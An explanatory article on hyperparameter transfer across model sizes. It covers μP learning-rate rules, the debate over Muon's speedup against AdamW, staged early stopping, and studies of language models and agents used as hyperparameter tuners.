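In the earlier worked example, the simple method levelled off at 0.80, and the complex one needed two trials of 10 GPU-hours each to match it. Suppose the complex method has a small version that trains in 0.1 GPU-hour, and its best settings carry over perfectly to the full version. Two small trials and one full run would reach 0.80 using 10.2 GPU-hours instead of 20. Ten small trials and one full run would reach 0.873 using 11 GPU-hours instead of 100. The simple method would gain almost nothing from the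 same approach, because its trials already take little compute.

To convert settings for a larger model, researchers can tune several small models, fit a formula to the best values and extrapolate, as Wen and colleagues did for their 1.2-billion-parameter models. Alternatively, they can work out from theory how each setting should change with size.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

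A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, found that the best learning rate for a small image classifier changed by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. The rate that worked best at width 256 gave very bad results at width 8,192.

The reason is that each output of a hidden layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. With *n* inputs, output *i* is

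*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

One step of Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. The gradient depends on the inputs, so these changes tend to push the output in the same direction instead of cancelling out. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the output changes by up to about *n*η, where *n* is the network's width. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096, so a learning rate that works well for the narrow network can make the wide one unstable.

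Lowering the learning rate for every layer, however, makes the embedding layer learn too slowly. That layer looks up one list of numbers for each token, with no sum over the width, so each update changes its outputs by about η at any width. If the rate falls by a factor of 16, the embeddings learn 16 times too slowly.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each part of the network its own rule, so that one step changes the outputs of every layer by about the same amount at any width. If 0.008 is the best learning rate for AdamW at a width of 256, the conversion to a width of 4,096 is:

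| Part of the model | Rule | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | leave unchanged | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Hidden matrices | divide by 16 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Output layer | divide by 16 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

μP also makes the output layer's starting weights smaller and changes a scaling factor in the attention layers. The researcher then runs an ordinary search on the small model, converts the winning settings and trains the large model once.

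Yang and colleagues tested transfer on a translation model. Their compute budget allowed either 5 trials at full width or 64 at a quarter of the width, and they repeated each search 25 times. The median translation scores were close, at 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer, but direct tuning was much less reliable. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for transfer. When they copied the small model's settings without μP, training failed.

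They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they trained GPT-3 with its original settings. Tuning may not account for all of the improvement, because they accidentally gave the two large models different kinds of attention and also trained the tuned one at higher numerical precision.

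### Where transfer breaks down

The theory behind μP assumes that training takes few steps compared with the model's width and that changes in the weights line up fully with the inputs. Neither is true of real language models. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated why μP still works. They started from a common setup in which every layer's learning rate falls with width, listed four differences between it and μP, and tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's benefit with AdamW came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate, so people who use AdamW can get most of the benefit by changing only that rate.

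The rule covers width only. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs still needed lower learning rates and proposed a cube-root correction, which halves the rate for a run eight times as long. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reported that μP transferred well between image models of different widths but not to a much deeper one.

Reusing a learning rate on deeper models requires a separate scaling rule. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested one on models with 8 to 24 layers, using a version of the Muon optimizer. The best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with the rule, but fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without it. The rule made good settings easier to find, though the best losses were about the same either way.

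Some settings may not transfer at all. Yang and colleagues warn that the right amount of regularization, including dropout and weight decay, depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model. Failed transfer is also hard to notice. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) compares transferred settings with direct tuning on a small artificial task, but uses μP for its language models without making that comparison, because full searches at the target size would have taken too much compute.

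### Was Muon's shrinking lead a tuning artefact?

Careful studies may disagree about the Muon optimizer because they use different rules to transfer settings from small models to large ones. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues found no such decline. They used models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, tuned each optimizer extensively at 190 million parameters, and used transfer rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, Soap and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW.

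Muon's lead depended on the rule for adjusting settings as models grew. When Qiu and colleagues kept the same settings at every size, the lead quickly disappeared. When they used a rule that works for AdamW, scaling the learning rate and weight decay inversely with width, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×.

Muon needs a different rule because it orthogonalizes its updates, which already keeps their effect steady as the model gets wider. Its learning rate, η, should therefore stay the same for square hidden matrices. Weight decay usually multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the weight decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that ηλ should be inversely proportional to the width for every optimizer they tested. AdamW meets this condition with a fixed λ because its η falls, but Muon needs a smaller λ as width grows. The largest model in the study was three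 times as wide as the smallest, so using the same λ for both would have made Muon's weight decay three times too strong in the largest.

Wen and colleagues may have run into this problem, because they retuned weight decay for AdamW as the models grew but kept one value for Muon. Their test for which settings needed retuning ignored differences in loss large enough to hide a good part of Muon's lead at 1.2 billion parameters. It is also suspicious that Muon's speedup fell from roughly 1.3× at 520 million parameters, the largest size at which they searched for its settings directly, to 1.1× at 1.2 billion, where they extrapolated the settings. They checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon.

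The 1.4× figure has weaknesses too. Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models by halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay, and found no meaningful improvement. But they used the same batch size throughout, and Wen and colleagues had found that AdamW's best batch size changes with scale. Qiu and colleagues also trained every model in the comparison on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Wen and colleagues' losses imply a lead of nearly 1.2×. The 1.1× figure is closer to the results of longer runs.

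#### The Hyperball evidence

The 2026 paper on Hyperball also suggests that weight decay was part of the problem. In models with normalization layers, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant has little effect on the output, so what matters is how far each step turns the matrix. The same step turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay therefore controls the turning indirectly, by limiting the matrix's size. Hyperball fixes the size at its starting value *R* and makes every step a set fraction of it:

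*W* ← *R* · Normalize(*W* − η*R* · Normalize(*u*)),

where *u* is the optimizer's proposed update and Normalize rescales a matrix to size 1.

Hyperball raised Muon's speedup from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and the speedup grew with longer training. Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to transfer. When Wen and colleagues varied depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for ordinary AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon. The rates they tested were a factor of 1.4 apart, so the best rate with Hyperball moved by only one step.

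The higher speedup overstates Muon's own advantage, because that comparison used Hyperball with Muon but not with AdamW. In a public contest to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible, Hyperball reduced AdamW's count from 5,625 to 4,875, while Muon needed 3,325 with or without it. Wen and colleagues report that Muon with Hyperball beat AdamW by 0.04 at 8 billion parameters, but both runs used settings chosen by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how the two compare when fully tuned.

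Muon's lead seems to last in some larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image generators of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon's best image-quality score was 12.9% to 19.1% better than AdamW's. However, AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at every size because Muon's steps took longer.

#### Predicting the lead at larger sizes

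Wen and colleagues' prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters came from fitting a separate scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data, for each optimizer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, argue that separate fits are unreliable. The usual formula is

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Very different combinations of *A* and α can fit the same runs almost equally well. When they refitted AdamW's law with one run left out at a time, *A* came to 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612.

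Their alternative fits the formula to AdamW and then gives every other optimizer only two numbers, which multiply *N* and *D*. If the multiplier for *D* is 2, a model trained with that optimizer learns as much from each token as it would from two with AdamW. Muon's multiplier for *D* was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another, and its multiplier for *N* was close to 1 on both. When fitted only to models below 1 billion parameters, this law predicted losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits.

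But the law can't show whether Muon's lead shrinks as models grow, because it uses the same multipliers at every size. It also fitted Muon's runs much less closely than a separate law did. When Volkova and colleagues measured training time instead of tokens, Muon's multiplier fell from 2.08 to 1.01, though its multiplier for model size rose to 1.22.

Some of the shrinkage to 1.1× was therefore probably a tuning artefact, but it isn't clear how much. Finding out would take full searches for both optimizers on the same model of at least a billion parameters, including long training runs, and none of these studies did that.

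### Promoting promising runs in stages

Methods such as Hyperband and ASHA also save compute by automatically stopping poor trials early, but early results can be misleading. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) followed 12 small language model configurations through stages lasting from 2 minutes to 12 hours, on two machines with different GPUs.

The eventual winner ranked only 10th and 8th on the two machines after 5 minutes. It came fourth on average in a repeated 10-minute stage, so keeping only the best three would have eliminated it. It stayed in the comparison because Chavarro Polania had decided in advance to keep it as a reference. It then came first in all four 60-minute runs and all four 12-hour runs, while the leader at 10 minutes finished third.

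The winner was also the largest of the three finalists, and short time limits favour small models. In the 2-minute test, the smallest model processed about four times as many tokens as the eventual winner. Early stopping can therefore put complex methods at a further disadvantage unless the first elimination comes late enough.

The whole procedure took 169 GPU-hours, including 144 for the three finalists' 12-hour runs. Giving all nine candidates from the repeated 10-minute stage a 12-hour run would have taken 432 GPU-hours for that last stage alone. Because the discarded candidates were not run for 12 hours, one of them might have won.

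### Language models as tuners

A language model has read a great deal about machine learning, so it might suggest good settings without many trials. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested this on eight tabular datasets, with five random seeds each. At every step, the language model saw a description of the data, the best configuration so far and the history of earlier attempts, then proposed one new configuration. Random search and Bayesian optimization drew from the same search space. These are the average validation accuracies of the best configuration found so far:

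| Configurations tried | Random search | Bayesian optimization | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 89.2% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| 40 | 90.0% | 89.9% | not tested on all datasets |

The language model's apparent head start of 5 points over random search comes from a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees, which the program tested first, before contacting the language model.

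To remove this advantage, Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default as its first trial. The language model then led by only 0.20 points after two configurations. It was 0.09 points behind after five, which could be chance, and 0.37 behind after twelve. On test data, the language model's final choices were no better than the default. Seven language models from five companies all started at 88.7% because their first trial was the same default.

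On one dataset, the main language model kept suggesting configurations close to the default and scored 73.3% on the test data, while random search reached 82.4%. That dataset accounts for most of the classical methods' lead in test accuracy, and the methods were almost level on the other seven. Stronger language models have since come out, so the accuracies may be out of date, but comparisons still need to give every method the same default.

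Language models tune better when they are combined with a conventional search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each to tune a language model of about 50 million parameters in five-minute trials. Lower scores are better, and the starting settings scored 0.991. Random search reached 0.9873, the best conventional method reached 0.9768, and an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the training code reached 0.9770. A hybrid, in which Opus adjusted about 30% of a conventional method's proposals, reached 0.9739. With only three repeats per method, the hybrid's lead is promising but not certain.

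Some of the language models also kept proposing settings that needed too much memory. In two of the systems, 48% and 61% of trials failed for this reason, compared with 11% for the best conventional method.

#### Agents save labour more than compute

Agents can run experiments around the clock, which saves researchers' time but doesn't reduce the cost of the GPUs. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video over 27 days on 16 H100 GPUs. If a person needed ten minutes to set up and read each experiment, the same work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The GPUs were available for 10,368 GPU-hours, which would cost about $21,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and running the agents adds to that cost. The 24-hour budgets in the nine-method comparison left out the time the language models took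 to produce their suggestions.

Agents can reduce the compute needed if they find better experiments to run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an agent 8 GPUs for 12 hours to improve published models on scientific tasks. In a second test, the agent had the same budget but could change only the hyperparameters. On Mars-Bench, one of the tasks with a large difference, the agent's improvement was 46.4 when it could change anything and 4.6 when it could only tune. Its main idea there was to redesign the loss.

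Half of the 20 published baselines already had tuned settings, yet an agent could still improve some of them by other means. For a fair comparison, a team that uses an agent for 96 GPU-hours to improve its own method should give the baseline the same agent and the same GPU-hours.

### Who gains from cheaper tuning?

Small experiments can also strengthen a neglected baseline. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared ordinary Muon with a version whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both used the same settings, ordinary Muon appeared to need 1.52 times as much compute as the new version. After each was tuned separately, the ratio fell to 1.03. The whole study ran on one NVIDIA T4, an old and inexpensive GPU, so the new version's developers could easily have done this tuning themselves.

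However, a small experiment can also make a new method look less useful than it is. The models in this study had between 1.9 and 15 million active parameters (the parameters used for each token), and the share of the advantage that survived tuning rose from about 10% at the smallest size to 21% at the largest. Someone who tested only the smallest size might have dismissed an improvement that grows with scale, although the trend is uncertain because the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting.

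Xin also tried to predict the largest model's settings from the two smaller ones. The predicted values were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, which raised the loss by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the new version. These increases are sizeable compared with the true gap of 0.0051 between the versions, but they were similar enough that the gap at the predicted settings was still 0.0045. Imperfect settings predicted from smaller models can therefore still rank two methods correctly, provided that the errors raise both losses by about the same amount.

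That is less likely when one method is old and the other is new. AdamW has had a transfer rule since 2022, while people adopting Muon had to work out their own, and Qiu and colleagues found that two of the early attempts didn't transfer properly when only the width changed. Small differences in the code matter too. The Kimi developers' version of Muon multiplies each update by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. According to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), its learning rate must fall by the same factor, so a model 16 times as wide needs a quarter of the rate. The original Muon can keep the same rate, while AdamW needs a sixteenth of it.

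Deriving a rule usually takes only a few lines of algebra, but the rule doesn't always work. For Soap, Qiu and colleagues found that the theoretical rule failed from the first steps of training, and they had to divide Soap's matrices into blocks of a fixed size before the settings would transfer. The inventors of a new optimizer have to derive a rule, correct it if it fails, and test the result at several sizes before small trials can replace large ones.
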